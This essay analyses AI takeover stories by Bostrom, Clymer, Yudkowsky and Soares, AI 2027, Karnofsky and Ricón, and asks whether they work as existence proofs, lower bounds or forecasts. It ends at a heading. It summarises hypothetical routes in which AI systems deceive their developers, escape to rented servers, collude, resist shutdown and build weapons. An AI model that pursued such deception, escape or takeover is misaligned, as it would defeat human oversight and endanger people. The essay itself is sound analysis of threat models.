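# AI takeover stories as existence proofs rather than forecasts

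## What are AI takeover stories, and what do their authors claim for them?

An AI takeover story is a step-by-step account of how an artificial intelligence system could gain decisive power over humanity or destroy it. Researchers who worry about advanced AI write such stories mostly for readers who grant that machines may become very capable but ask how a computer program would defeat eight billion people. Authors often say that they tell the story to show that such a defeat is feasible, not to predict events, which could take many other courses.

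In a short example of a takeover story, a company trains an AI system that ends up with a goal its makers did not intend. The system copies itself to rented computers outside the company, earns money there by writing software under false names, and pays a laboratory to produce a virus whose purpose the staff do not understand. The virus kills most people, and machines under the system's control keep the power stations running. This chain of events is a *route*, one complete way to get from the starting situation to takeover. A takeover story describes one route. Each part that must succeed (the escape, the money, the virus, the power supply) is a *step*. A step may have several *methods*. The system could raise its money by fraud or by trading shares instead of by programming, and the route would still work.

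A reader can treat a takeover story as a *forecast* or as an *existence proof*. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable it is, and later events can count for or against it. An existence proof is an argument that something is possible, made by giving one case of it. The term comes from mathematics, where the number 2 proves that an even prime exists. Takeover stories are usually written to support the *capability claim*, which is that a sufficiently capable AI could take over by some route, whether or not anyone has described that route. This claim leaves open whether anyone will build such a system and whether it would try to take over.

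### Stories that come with a disclaimer

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave an influential early version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, describes the scenario's four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can help improve its own design but still depends on them. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the system takes over most of the work of improving itself, and its intelligence rises explosively. In the covert preparation phase, the AI forms a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it needs to. In the overt implementation phase, it no longer has to hide and carries out the plan, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition.

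Bostrom says very little about specific methods, such as a break-in or a weapon, and instead lists six abilities that he calls superpowers: intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. By his definition, an AI has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. A reader who accepts that an AI has all six at that level has already accepted most of the conclusion, so the four phases work as a template for stories that gives the order of the steps but not the methods.

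Bostrom's case does not depend on the four phases either. A reader's notes on the same chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quote him drawing his conclusion "without knowing anything about the detailed means that a superintelligence would adopt". He thought that a superintelligence would likely rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its own goals if it had no intellectual peers and humans had arranged no effective safety measures in advance. This is a *general argument*, meaning a case for the capability claim that rests on the agent's superior ability and names no route. It also goes beyond the capability claim, because "likely" is a claim about probability.

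Critics who saw this challenged the general argument rather than the phases. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, rejected the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that made humans dominant. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also hedged the book as a whole, writing in the preface that he expected it to contain many mistakes, as Brundage (2015) notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*.

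Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, instead specifies the methods in "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (2025). His AI, U3, takes three months to develop a molecular machine that turns biological molecules into their mirror images, and another month to develop nanoscale tools that assemble those molecules into a cell membrane. The result is mirror life, organisms made of reversed versions of the molecules that living things normally use. A mirror-life mould and conventional war between humans then kill most of the population. Clymer calls the story neither a prediction nor pure fantasy. This description places it somewhere between merely possible and expected, but doesn't give a probability.

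Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had told a brief story about nanotechnology in 2022, and his co-author Nate Soares explain more explicitly why their story is not a forecast. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a story about an AI called Sable, and in *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the book's online resources, they write that it "isn't a prediction". They explain that each choice they made in writing it may look plausible on its own, but after a handful of choices the probability of that particular path is very low. They add that an outcome can be more predictable than the path to it, because many paths lead to the same outcome. Their disclaimer therefore covers only the path. They are confident about the outcome, and the book's title is a conditional forecast of it.

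The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where both men work, uses such stories for another purpose. In *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* it presents concrete scenarios to correct false assumptions about artificial superintelligence (ASI), such as the assumption that governments would have time to respond effectively after someone deployed one. Even an improbable story can do this, because one coherent case without a long warning period is enough to show someone who took that period for granted that it was an assumption. But MIRI also makes loose forecasts about what the routes to extinction have in common. The features it considers relatively likely in any extinction scenario include the AI acting covertly until it is confident of winning with a first strike, and acquiring better software and more hardware.

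"Not a prediction" is ambiguous, because an author can decline to forecast the specific route to takeover and still forecast its general features or the outcome.

### A scenario offered as a forecast

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe the scenario in *AI 2027* as their best guess and write that "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 through a series of AI models that speed up the company's own research, and it has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". The race ending is a full takeover, in which the AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and drones kill the survivors.

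Eli Lifland and his colleagues had a motive close to that of the other authors. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland complained about people who talk about "some sort of AI takeover" without working through what it would look like. He and his colleagues therefore gave dates and quantities, so that readers could later work out who had been right.

AI 2027 qualifies its forecast without withdrawing it. It presents its scenario as one of many possible futures, and treats its claims up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than those about later years, when AI-accelerated research begins to drive events. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), while their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at 50%, were somewhat later.

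Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had published dated predictions before. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement of the scenario, compares his 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", with what happened. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but he had predicted mid-2024. AI first beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, but he had predicted 2025. The announcement still describes the post as a remarkable success. Readers may disagree, but they can check that judgment against the dates he gave.

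A forecast can be scored only if events can settle it by a known time. If it gives a probability, a standard measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who said 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, and a low average over many claims marks a good forecaster. If the forecast gives a quantity, it can be compared with the actual figure. *AI 2027* predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would climb from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13. An existence proof can't be scored in either way, because the claim "an AI could take over by this route" gives no date or probability. It would be refuted by a flaw in the route, such as a step that physics forbids or one that the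 agent in the story could not carry out by any method. Ten years without a takeover would not refute it, nor would a takeover by another route.

The SWE-bench comparison comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which AI Futures graded its own scenario. It estimated how fast the world had moved relative to each quantitative prediction, and put the aggregate at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. Some measures outpaced that aggregate. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, against a predicted date of June. The research organisation METR measures the length of coding task that AI systems can complete. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace of AI Futures' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published, because that curve contained an error.

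The headline figure also depends on how the claims are averaged. Taken claim by claim, the mean is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent. AI Futures averaged by category instead, because seven of the fifteen claims concerned computing power and would have dominated the result. That reason is defensible, and the choice lowered AI Futures' own grade.

They then moved their dates. The scenario had the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence happening during 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After an adjustment for slower expected growth in computing power and staff, it would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A forecaster who misses can keep the same story and change the dates in this way.

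These grades cover only the opening stretch of the scenario, though. The claims that could be graded in early 2026 concerned benchmark scores, revenue, computing power, the habits of coding agents, and one company's lead over another. None was a step by which an AI takes control from humans. A score of 65 percent, or even 100 percent, measures how quickly the world is moving through the early part of the scenario. It doesn't show whether an AI could carry out the race ending, and on that question *AI 2027* is in the same position as Clymer's story.

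### What becomes of the label in public

Takeover stories reached a large audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. News outlets then tried to explain how this could happen. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported that, according to people in the industry, AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Would AI Actually Kill All Humans?* described five scenarios, ordered from the vaguest to the most precise, and argued that this order also ran from least to most probable. Yudkowsky and Soares had declined to judge their own scenario by its probability.

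Other outlets included a caveat but then obscured it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* introduced its routes to catastrophe (biological or chemical weapons, a crippling cyberattack, a dangerous concentration of power) with the words "in theory", and cautioned that no scientific method can determine the odds. It then listed estimates of the probability of catastrophe, including computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent. Those estimates cover catastrophe by any route, but a hurried reader could easily apply them to the specific routes listed above.

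Live Science published an extract from a 2026 book by the biophysicist Gregory Stock under the title *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* The introduction makes clear that Stock does not believe in doomsday scenarios of this kind, but the line under the headline presents the extract as showing how things "would likely play out" if an AI did want to be rid of humanity.

Specialists also leave out the disclaimer that a story isn't a forecast, sometimes with good reason. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, summarizes the Sable story in a few sentences without its disclaimer. Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability and more on a chain of gradually stronger systems inside believable institutions. He wants to know which dangers to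 prepare for, so he is right to ask how likely each story is. But Yudkowsky and Soares never claimed that events would go the way the Sable story does. His criticism would count against what they did claim only if a sudden jump were impossible and every other route to takeover also needed one.

This leaves open what a takeover story establishes if it is not a forecast, and how much of the capability claim still holds if a critic shows that a step in the story is implausible or could not work.

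## When does a story show that something is possible?

The equation 1729 = 1³ + 12³ = 9³ + 10³ proves that some whole number is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. Anyone can check it, since 1 + 1728 and 729 + 1000 both equal 1729. Such numbers are rare (1729 and 4104 are the only ones below 10,000), but their rarity doesn't affect the proof, because one example is enough to show that such a number exists.

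A single error could invalidate the proof. If it had 11³ in place of 10³, the second sum would be 2060 and the equation would prove nothing. The theorem would still be true, and someone could prove it with 4104 = 2³ + 16³ = 9³ + 15³. To refute the theorem itself, a critic would have to show that no number has the property, which is much harder than finding an error in one sum.

Mathematicians also accept non-constructive existence proofs, which show that an example exists without verifying any particular one. For example, one can prove that an irrational number (one that is not a ratio of two whole numbers) raised to an irrational power can be rational. The square root of 2 is irrational. Let *x* = √2^√2. If *x* is rational, it is an example. If *x* is irrational, then *x*^√2 is an example, because it equals √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2, which is rational. One of the two must work, but the proof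 doesn't show which.

A takeover story resembles the 1729 proof because it gives readers one case to check. The general argument, that an agent far more capable than humanity would find some way to win, resembles the non-constructive proof. A critic who finds a bad step in a story therefore weakens only that example. To refute the general argument, the critic has to attack its premises, as Ernest Davis did when he denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power.

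Both comparisons are imperfect. A reader can check the sums for 1729 in a minute, but can't check that a story's AI would design a working virus or that the laboratory's staff would not ask what it was for. The general argument depends on claims about the world, whereas the proof about √2 needs only the rules for powers and the fact that every real number is either rational or irrational. A takeover story has the form of an existence proof, but how much it proves depends on how much of it someone has been able to check.

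### Four grades of possibility

The word "possible" has some senses that are much stronger than others. *The Epistemology of Modality*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a claim as metaphysically possible if it is true in at least one possible world, meaning one way the world might have been. Many philosophers regard this as the widest sense. The entry also gives examples of much narrower senses. Material objects cannot move faster than light, because physics forbids it. A traveller cannot get from Rome to New York in under three hours, because no available vehicle is fast enough. Whether Lisa can fit a beach umbrella and a beach chair into the trunk of her car is a practical question about the car.

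Four grades of possibility are enough for takeover stories. An outcome is *consistent* if its description contains no contradiction. It is *physically allowed* if it breaks no law of nature. It is *buildable* if somebody with ample time and money could bring it about, using tools that exist or that existing tools could make. It is *achievable* if a particular agent could bring it about with the time and resources it has, while other people try to stop it. An achievable outcome also meets the three weaker conditions, but an outcome can meet those three without being achievable for a given agent.

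In Joshua Clymer's story, the AI U3 takes about four months to complete two critical pieces of the technology for making living cells from mirror-image molecules. Such cells break no known law of physics, and laboratories may well learn to make them. But a chemist could be sure that they can be built and still think that schedule absurd.

A story has to reach the fourth grade to support the capability claim, because that claim is about what an AI could do to people who would resist. A lower grade is enough for a more modest purpose. For example, if a reader believes that physics rules out self-copying machines smaller than a grain of sand, pointing to bacteria will correct that belief without any story.

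Before judging the fourth grade, the reader has to decide what the AI can do and hold that constant. Otherwise an author can make any step work by making the AI a little more capable, until the story shows only that an AI able to take every step could take every step. Nick Bostrom's "superpowers" come close to this circularity. The steps must also be achievable together. An AI might have enough money to rent computers or pay a laboratory but not both, or it might be unable to stay hidden while building a robot workforce.

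Speakers also use "could" to report only what they know. *The Epistemology of Modality* also gives an example in which "must" expresses the speaker's evidence: "Mark must be in the room, since I hear him in there." Similarly, "the AI could persuade the staff" may mean only that the speaker can think of nothing that would prevent it. The less people know about a subject, the more they will find possible in this sense, so someone who knows no chemistry will find more chemical weapons "possible" than a chemist will.

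### Explaining how something could be so

Philosophers of history have long discussed explanations that aim only to show that an event was possible. In *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, a chapter of his 1957 book *Laws and Explanation in History*, William Dray argued that an explanation is sometimes complete once it shows that the event need not have caused surprise. He was disagreeing with a common view in the 1950s that to explain an event is to show why it had to happen, or at least why people should have expected it.

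Dray's example comes from a baseball broadcast in Victoria, British Columbia. The announcer said a long fly ball was going to hit high up on the centre-field fence, then reported that the fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high couldn't work out how. The fielder had run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the rear of centre field. Knowing this removes the listeners' reason for thinking that the catch could not have happened, but it doesn't explain why he made the effort, and nobody could have predicted the catch from it. Dray called this explaining *how-possibly* and contrasted it with explaining *why-necessarily*. A how-possibly explanation can fully answer its own question, although it always makes sense to go on and ask why.

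Takeover stories mostly answer questions of this sort. A sceptic protests that a computer program has no hands, much as Dray's listeners protested that fielders can't jump twenty feet into the air. The hired laboratory explains how the program could act without hands, as the ladder explained the catch. If the lack of hands was the sceptic's only objection, one credible story is enough to answer it. A sceptic who also thinks somebody would notice the plan in time needs a different story, or a longer one.

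But Dray's listeners already had good reason to believe in the catch. They trusted the announcer, and the spectators could see the ladder. No one has seen an AI take over, and the author also invented the laboratory, which explains the takeover the way the ladder explains the catch. So the story can remove a reason for disbelief without giving the reader a reason to believe.

The later paper *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* distinguishes two tasks that Dray's term can cover. The first is to show that an event did not contradict what people already believed, even though it appeared to. The second is to offer a potential account of how the event came about, usually followed by others, and so map the space of possibilities. Clymer's story is best suited to the first task when read alone, but it begins to do the second when read alongside *AI 2027* and the Sable story.

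Scientists face a related difficulty with computer simulations. In some dry regions vegetation grows in regular bands, known as tiger bush, and simulations can produce bands that look very similar. The resemblance doesn't show whether the simulated process is the real cause or only one that could make such bands. Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, noted that philosophers agree surprisingly little on where to draw the line between "how possibly" and "how actually". She attributed part of the trouble to people neglecting how abstractly they describe the thing they want explained. The level of abstraction also matters for takeover stories. A biologist might show that the mirror-life mould Clymer's AI uses to win would not grow. That would refute the detailed claim that an AI could win with this mould. The more general claim, that it could win with a weapon that spreads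 by itself, could still be true but would have less support.

According to Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, a model is evidence for a claim about possibility but doesn't settle it. A story is weaker evidence because its author decides what happens next, whereas a simulation computes what follows from its assumptions, and the result may surprise the person who wrote it. Readers of takeover stories also have no agreed scale for weighing such evidence, since Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien, in *How-possibly explanations in economics*, treat the value of how-possibly explanations as an open question even for economic models.

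### Imagining it and running it

Most readers test a story by trying to picture the events. David Hume thought this was a good test of at least one kind of possibility. He wrote that people can form the idea of a golden mountain and may conclude that such a mountain could exist. In 1993 Stephen Yablo proposed a more demanding version, which *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends with some changes. On Yablo's account, a person finds a claim conceivable if they can imagine a *world* that they judge would make the claim true. The world around the golden mountain has to make sense too, so picturing the mountain alone isn't enough.

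In 1998, Peter van Inwagen applied this test to philosophers' confident claim that a naturally purple cow is possible. To imagine a world with such a cow, they would need to come up with a purple pigment that chemistry allows, and genetic instructions for producing it and placing it in the coat. Those instructions would have to fit into DNA that was still cow DNA. No philosopher has attempted this. Van Inwagen concluded that if Yablo is right, nobody has even an initial justification for believing that purple cows are possible.

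Van Inwagen did not doubt ordinary claims, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left. His opponents replied that his standard would make these unknowable too. Heimir Geirsson's example was the claim that President Kennedy could have died of natural causes. By van Inwagen's standard, nobody could know this without first working out how world history would have gone, and perhaps whether Jackie would still have married Onassis and what the wedding would have been like. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* takes a middle position. It dismisses the request for details about Kennedy but admits that the question about cow DNA is unsettling, and suggests using analogy with known cases to decide which details can be left out.

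That suggestion works well for takeover stories. Earning money by writing software under a false name is close to moving the table, since people already do it and a reader can leave the details to the author. A molecular machine finished in three months is much more like the purple cow. A reader can easily picture the finished machine, but the story leaves out the details that might make it impossible. Good writing can hide this difference, because a vivid page about the weapon spreading through a city does not show that the AI could have designed it.

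Imagining an event is also, at best, evidence of the wrong kind of possibility. Yablo and van Inwagen were arguing about metaphysical possibility, the broadest kind. A reader could accept everything Yablo says and still doubt that imagining an event shows that the laws of physics allow it, let alone that a particular AI could bring it about against resistance.

Actual events are firmer evidence of what is possible. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) lists inferring the possible from the actual as one of the sources of knowledge that van Inwagen accepts. For example, there are trees, so trees are possible. Vallicella likewise writes in *Notes on van Inwagen on Modal Epistemology* that if he sees that the cat has escaped into the backyard, he knows that it could escape.

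Security researchers rely on this kind of inference when they write an exploit, a program that makes use of a flaw in other software. If a researcher only describes how an attacker would use a suspected flaw, the software's makers may reply that some other safeguard would get in the way. The researcher then runs the exploit on a test machine, where by custom it does something harmless, such as opening the calculator. Once the calculator opens, the makers can no longer argue that the attack is impossible on that machine. They can still argue that it would fail on a newer version, or on a network with alert defenders, because the exploit has been shown to work only under the test conditions.

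A takeover story describes a takeover in words. Its writer can't test the whole sequence and wouldn't want to. Researchers can test single steps under safe conditions, and each success replaces part of the description with something that has happened. Separate tests don't show whether the steps would work one after another against people who had noticed the first.

### An objection about usefulness

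Even if a story shows that a catastrophe is possible, a government official might still ask what to do about it. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain that AI safety researchers, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms". In their view, these accounts focus on showing that catastrophe is conceivable and give little guidance for action. They do not specify how an AI with the wrong goals would cause large-scale damage. An official could then reasonably conclude that, unless AI suddenly leaps ahead, there is time to wait for clearer evidence.

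Their own paper describes the kind of mechanism they find missing. It concerns AI agents that would plan and carry out cyber operations for a military without human direction. Dubber and Lazar go through the seven stages of a standard model of a cyberattack and cite AI tools that already help with each. In June 2025, they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They considered independent decision-making in the last stage the weakest link, and called a reliable module to run the whole operation only "a technical possibility". They also admit that an agent spread over many distant computers would run slowly and be harder to hide, though they regard these as engineering problems.

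They can support some of their claims with real events. They answer the objection that autonomous agents would be too brittle to do much harm by citing the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread around the world in 2017 and did more than $14 billion of damage. Each worm was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt. Because these attacks happened, they are good evidence that economic damage on that scale is possible. The argument for catastrophe still depends on their account of what a cleverer program could add.

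The best reply to Dubber and Lazar starts by noting that they answered vagueness with a story. Their objection is strong against the general argument, which includes no mechanism, but much weaker against Clymer's story or *AI 2027*, which include many.

Safety engineers also look for possible failures before they know which are likely. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) compares his approach to NASA's. When NASA considers how a space mission could go severely wrong, it looks for failures plausible enough to be worth exploring or preventing, and it doesn't have to prove that any of them will occur. Bales applies this approach to a catastrophe in which several harms from AI, such as disinformation and wider access to dangerous weapons, make one another worse. He says this scenario is not meant to be the most probable future.

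But Bales's standard is "sufficiently plausible", which is stricter than "possible", because nobody can guard against everything that could conceivably go wrong with a rocket. He also leaves out the ways AI might help defenders, because he is interested in the worst cases. That is a sensible way to search for dangers, but a story written on the same principle has not yet been tested against the resistance that the fourth grade requires.

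Dubber and Lazar are right, then, that officials can't choose which danger to spend money on from possibility alone. But possibility does matter when officials decide whether to wait for clearer evidence. Dubber and Lazar make an exception for a sudden leap in capability, and an official who can't rule one out has to consider that the evidence might arrive too late. A detailed story can also suggest precautions, provided they don't depend on the attacker following the plot. Several of Dubber and Lazar's recommendations meet this condition, including that utilities be able to run water and power systems by hand and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest. These measures would be worth having however the AI got in, and they would also help against human hackers.

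### If the AI dies as well

Even a flawless story may prove less than people cite it for. Dubber and Lazar describe a rogue agent that might black out cities and be nearly impossible to remove, yet still control nothing. Their story ends in catastrophe, and a reader who cites it as an example of AI takeover is adding an outcome it doesn't include.

A blog post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that extinction stories invite a similar mistake. The post starts from Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that defeat by a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as every human dropping dead in the same second. If that happened to something like present society, the post argues, the AI would probably doom itself too, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts it needs. The processors that AI systems run on last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires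 one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few key firms at each step and much of the necessary skill in the heads of experienced engineers.

The AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself. But it would have to practise to be confident that it could, and according to the post, people would detect an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. It could instead try to persuade or enslave the people who have the skills, but there are many of them all over the world, so this would be harder than winning over a small group it chose.

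One commenter agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but complained that the post doesn't work through the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious ways to shorten that time. The criticism is fair, because five to seven years is a long time for a very capable system that already has working processors and some robots, and it might need to keep only a small part of the world's industry going. So the post doesn't show that an AI could never do without people, but it does identify a step that a takeover story has to include, even though an extinction story can omit it. In the short example that opened the previous section, the virus kills most people, and then machines under the system's control keep the power stations running. Keeping them running may be the hardest part of the plan, though the example covers it in a few words.

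An AI could also kill everyone without caring whether it survived. The post acknowledges this and compares it to murder-suicide among humans, but adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. An author can therefore leave the power stations out of a story about human extinction, but the usual motive, an AI securing its long-term goals, no longer fits.

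## Why would a story be a lower bound on what a capable agent could do?

Authors often claim more for a takeover story than that its events are possible. They call it a *lower bound*, a level that an agent's best result will at least reach, though it may go higher. If a tired hiker can reach a summit by noon on the marked path, a strong climber who knows the mountain can be there by noon as well, perhaps up a cliff that the hiker could never manage. Applied to takeover, the argument has three premises:

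1. The plan in the story would work if the agent carried it out as described.
2. The agent can perform each step at least as well as the story assumes.
3. The agent can find this plan or a better one.

If all three hold, the agent's best plan does at least as well as the plan in the story.

The mathematics takes one line. Let Π be the set of plans open to the agent, and let *V*(π) be the probability that plan π ends in takeover if the agent carries it out. Then for any plan π₀ in Π,

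max *V*(π) ≥ *V*(π₀),

where the maximum runs over every plan in Π. The largest number on a list can't be smaller than any number on it.

Suppose an agent has three plans, with success probabilities of 0, 5 and 30 percent. Its best chance is 30 percent, whichever plan an author describes. A story about only the 5 percent plan shows that the agent's best chance is at least 5 percent, but not that it would win. A story about only the hopeless plan shows that the best chance is at least zero, which is true of anything. A bad story therefore doesn't make the agent any less dangerous, but readers can't use it to judge how dangerous the agent is.

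The inequality holds for any numbers, so all the information has to come from the premises. An author can assume an agent capable enough to find the plan and skilled enough to carry it out, but that doesn't guarantee the plan would work, because success also depends on physics, the available equipment and the people who resist. In an extreme case from *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), by José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, an advanced AI housed in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and one sent to seventeenth-century London might not do much better. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the plan would work.

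The argument assumes a very capable agent, so the bound applies only to agents of that kind, and the argument doesn't show when anyone might build one. A stronger agent also doesn't always do better with the same plan. A company may watch its most powerful system much more closely than a weaker one, so that a trick that would have worked for the weaker system fails.

### A lower bound on what?

Writers use "lower bound" to describe what a technology can do or what an agent can do. Bacteria, for example, show that a self-copying machine can be at least as small as they are, whoever builds it. A lower bound on an agent also includes the claim that the agent could manage the necessary design work, money, time and secrecy, so a reader can accept the claim about the technology and still reject the one about the agent. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky moved from one use to the other within two sentences,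 from lower bounds on what nanotechnology can do to his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone.

Other lower bounds concern the result. If the plan in Joshua Clymer's two-year story would work, a capable AI could win in two years or less. But the fastest, surest and deadliest plans may all be different, and a bound on one measure doesn't apply to the others. An AI that wanted the best chance of success might take twenty years. Similarly, a story of slow takeover doesn't support Yudkowsky's warning about everyone dropping dead at once.

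Ricón read Yudkowsky's phrase differently again, as meaning the simplest threat, and complained that even the simplest one would strike many people as preposterous. He has a point about persuasion, because a bound convinces readers only if the plan relies on abilities they already grant. Someone who doubts that an AI could design tiny machines will learn nothing from a plan that starts with them. A plan that assumes less about the AI's abilities gives a stronger bound.

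### An army of ordinary minds

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, recaps Nick Bostrom's case about superpowers and then argues that the danger doesn't depend on it. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes AIs that are no cleverer than people, each able to do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He asks the reader to suppose that, for some weird reason, they coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the question of why they would for later essays.

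The danger comes from their number. Developers need far more computing power to train an AI system than to run it afterwards. Karnofsky adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ calculations, while running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing to run copies of it for

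10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years of work. That is enough for several hundred million copies working for a year each, which Karnofsky compares to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and to more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money, rent more machines and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, and their population might reach billions.

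Because people could still switch off the servers, Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need a headquarters, a property where they can safely run computers and factories. They could win over human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment after the takeover, and those allies could rent the property in their own names. Or the AIs could break into the systems of the company that runs them and make it look as though they were working hard for it. He thinks the danger would remain even if human-level AI were kept rare, because a single escaped copy could make a few more copies on hacked servers and recruit people to rent computing power for it, with little competition for the machines.

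Karnofsky strengthens the bound for each individual AI by relying on abilities people already have, such as writing software, committing fraud and renting servers. But hundreds of millions of workers who never quarrel, defect or tip off the police would have an ability that no human organisation has ever had, even if each of them is ordinary. He also relies on this cooperation to answer the common objection that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems will hold one another in check. He replies that this won't help if the AIs side with each other against people.

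The story's other weak point is the AIs' headquarters. Karnofsky calls his methods speculative and offers them only as examples. Where the argument most needs the headquarters to be secure, he stops telling a specific story and argues generally that a large population of AIs "would likely be able to find some way" to protect itself from shutdown.

Ricón accepts the core of Karnofsky's argument but disputes his estimate of how many AI copies could run, because an AI system needs memory as well as speed. His example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Its developers reportedly trained it on 1,024 graphics processors with up to 32 gigabytes of memory each, and the model fills about 350 gigabytes. Those processors are fast enough to run roughly 100,000 copies, but their memory could hold only 1,024 × 32 ÷ 350, or about 90. His correction is right in principle but probably too severe. Operators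 can run many separate conversations through one copy in memory, so 90 copies could do the work of many more than 90 agents. Even so, an estimate that leaves out memory could be wrong by a large factor.

He doesn't think the number matters much. His own scenario excludes nanotechnology beyond what biology can already do, runaway self-improvement, and any power to manipulate people beyond that of the best human con artist. That leaves speed, memory and planning. He asks readers to imagine that everyone at Google could communicate by telepathy, remember as much as they liked and think a hundred times faster. He believes such an entity could threaten humanity's existence, given enough time.

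In one of Ricón's sketches, the AI sets up a company online under a stolen identity. It poses as a reclusive engineer with an inheritance and hires an assistant to appear in person when necessary. It invents colleagues on the company's internal chat so that the real staff don't wonder how so few people get so much done. The company makes robots, and eventually the robots run the factory. Ricón notes that the plan could fail, because without nanotechnology the AI needs either cooperative people or many general-purpose robots, and he isn't sure that anyone can engineer great robots without trial and error and experts on site. His scenario assumes less than a nanotechnology story does, and it gives people more time to notice.

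### Predicting the winner but not the moves

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a post from April 2023, gives general reasons to expect that AI able to do the work of scientists across the hard sciences will outperform people immediately or very soon after someone builds the first such system. Evolution never selected human brains for science, and people can barely multiply two smallish numbers in their heads. Engineers can optimise a machine for science directly and run it on more hardware. MIRI thinks any one of several such advantages would be enough. It also cites the board game Go, where programs went within a year from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best.

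MIRI then argues that scientific ability would lead to a decisive advantage over humanity, because science is very powerful. If this is right, nobody needs to know the route, because many paths lead to the same outcome, as Yudkowsky and Soares later said with the Sable story. The post quotes Jack Rabuck, who had listened to an interview in which the host kept asking Yudkowsky for predictions. Rabuck thought the host had missed this point and was picturing human extinction as the end of a chain that would fail if any link broke.

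People often explain this with chess. Everyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict its moves. Anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. The blogger titotal reports in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that Robert Miles compared a fight between humanity and an advanced AI to such a game and concluded that there was no point in going into the details.

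In chess the prediction comes with a number. Under the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is *D* points below the opponent's has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Titotal puts his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. The gap of 2449 points gives him an expected score of roughly one in 1.3 million.

That confidence rests on a long record of games between players of known strength, who started with equal forces and obeyed the same rules. There is no such record for AI against humanity, and the forces would not be equal, since people would start with the armies, factories and power stations. In chess, the stronger player sometimes starts with fewer pieces, so we can test how much unequal forces matter.

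### The stronger player starts a rook down

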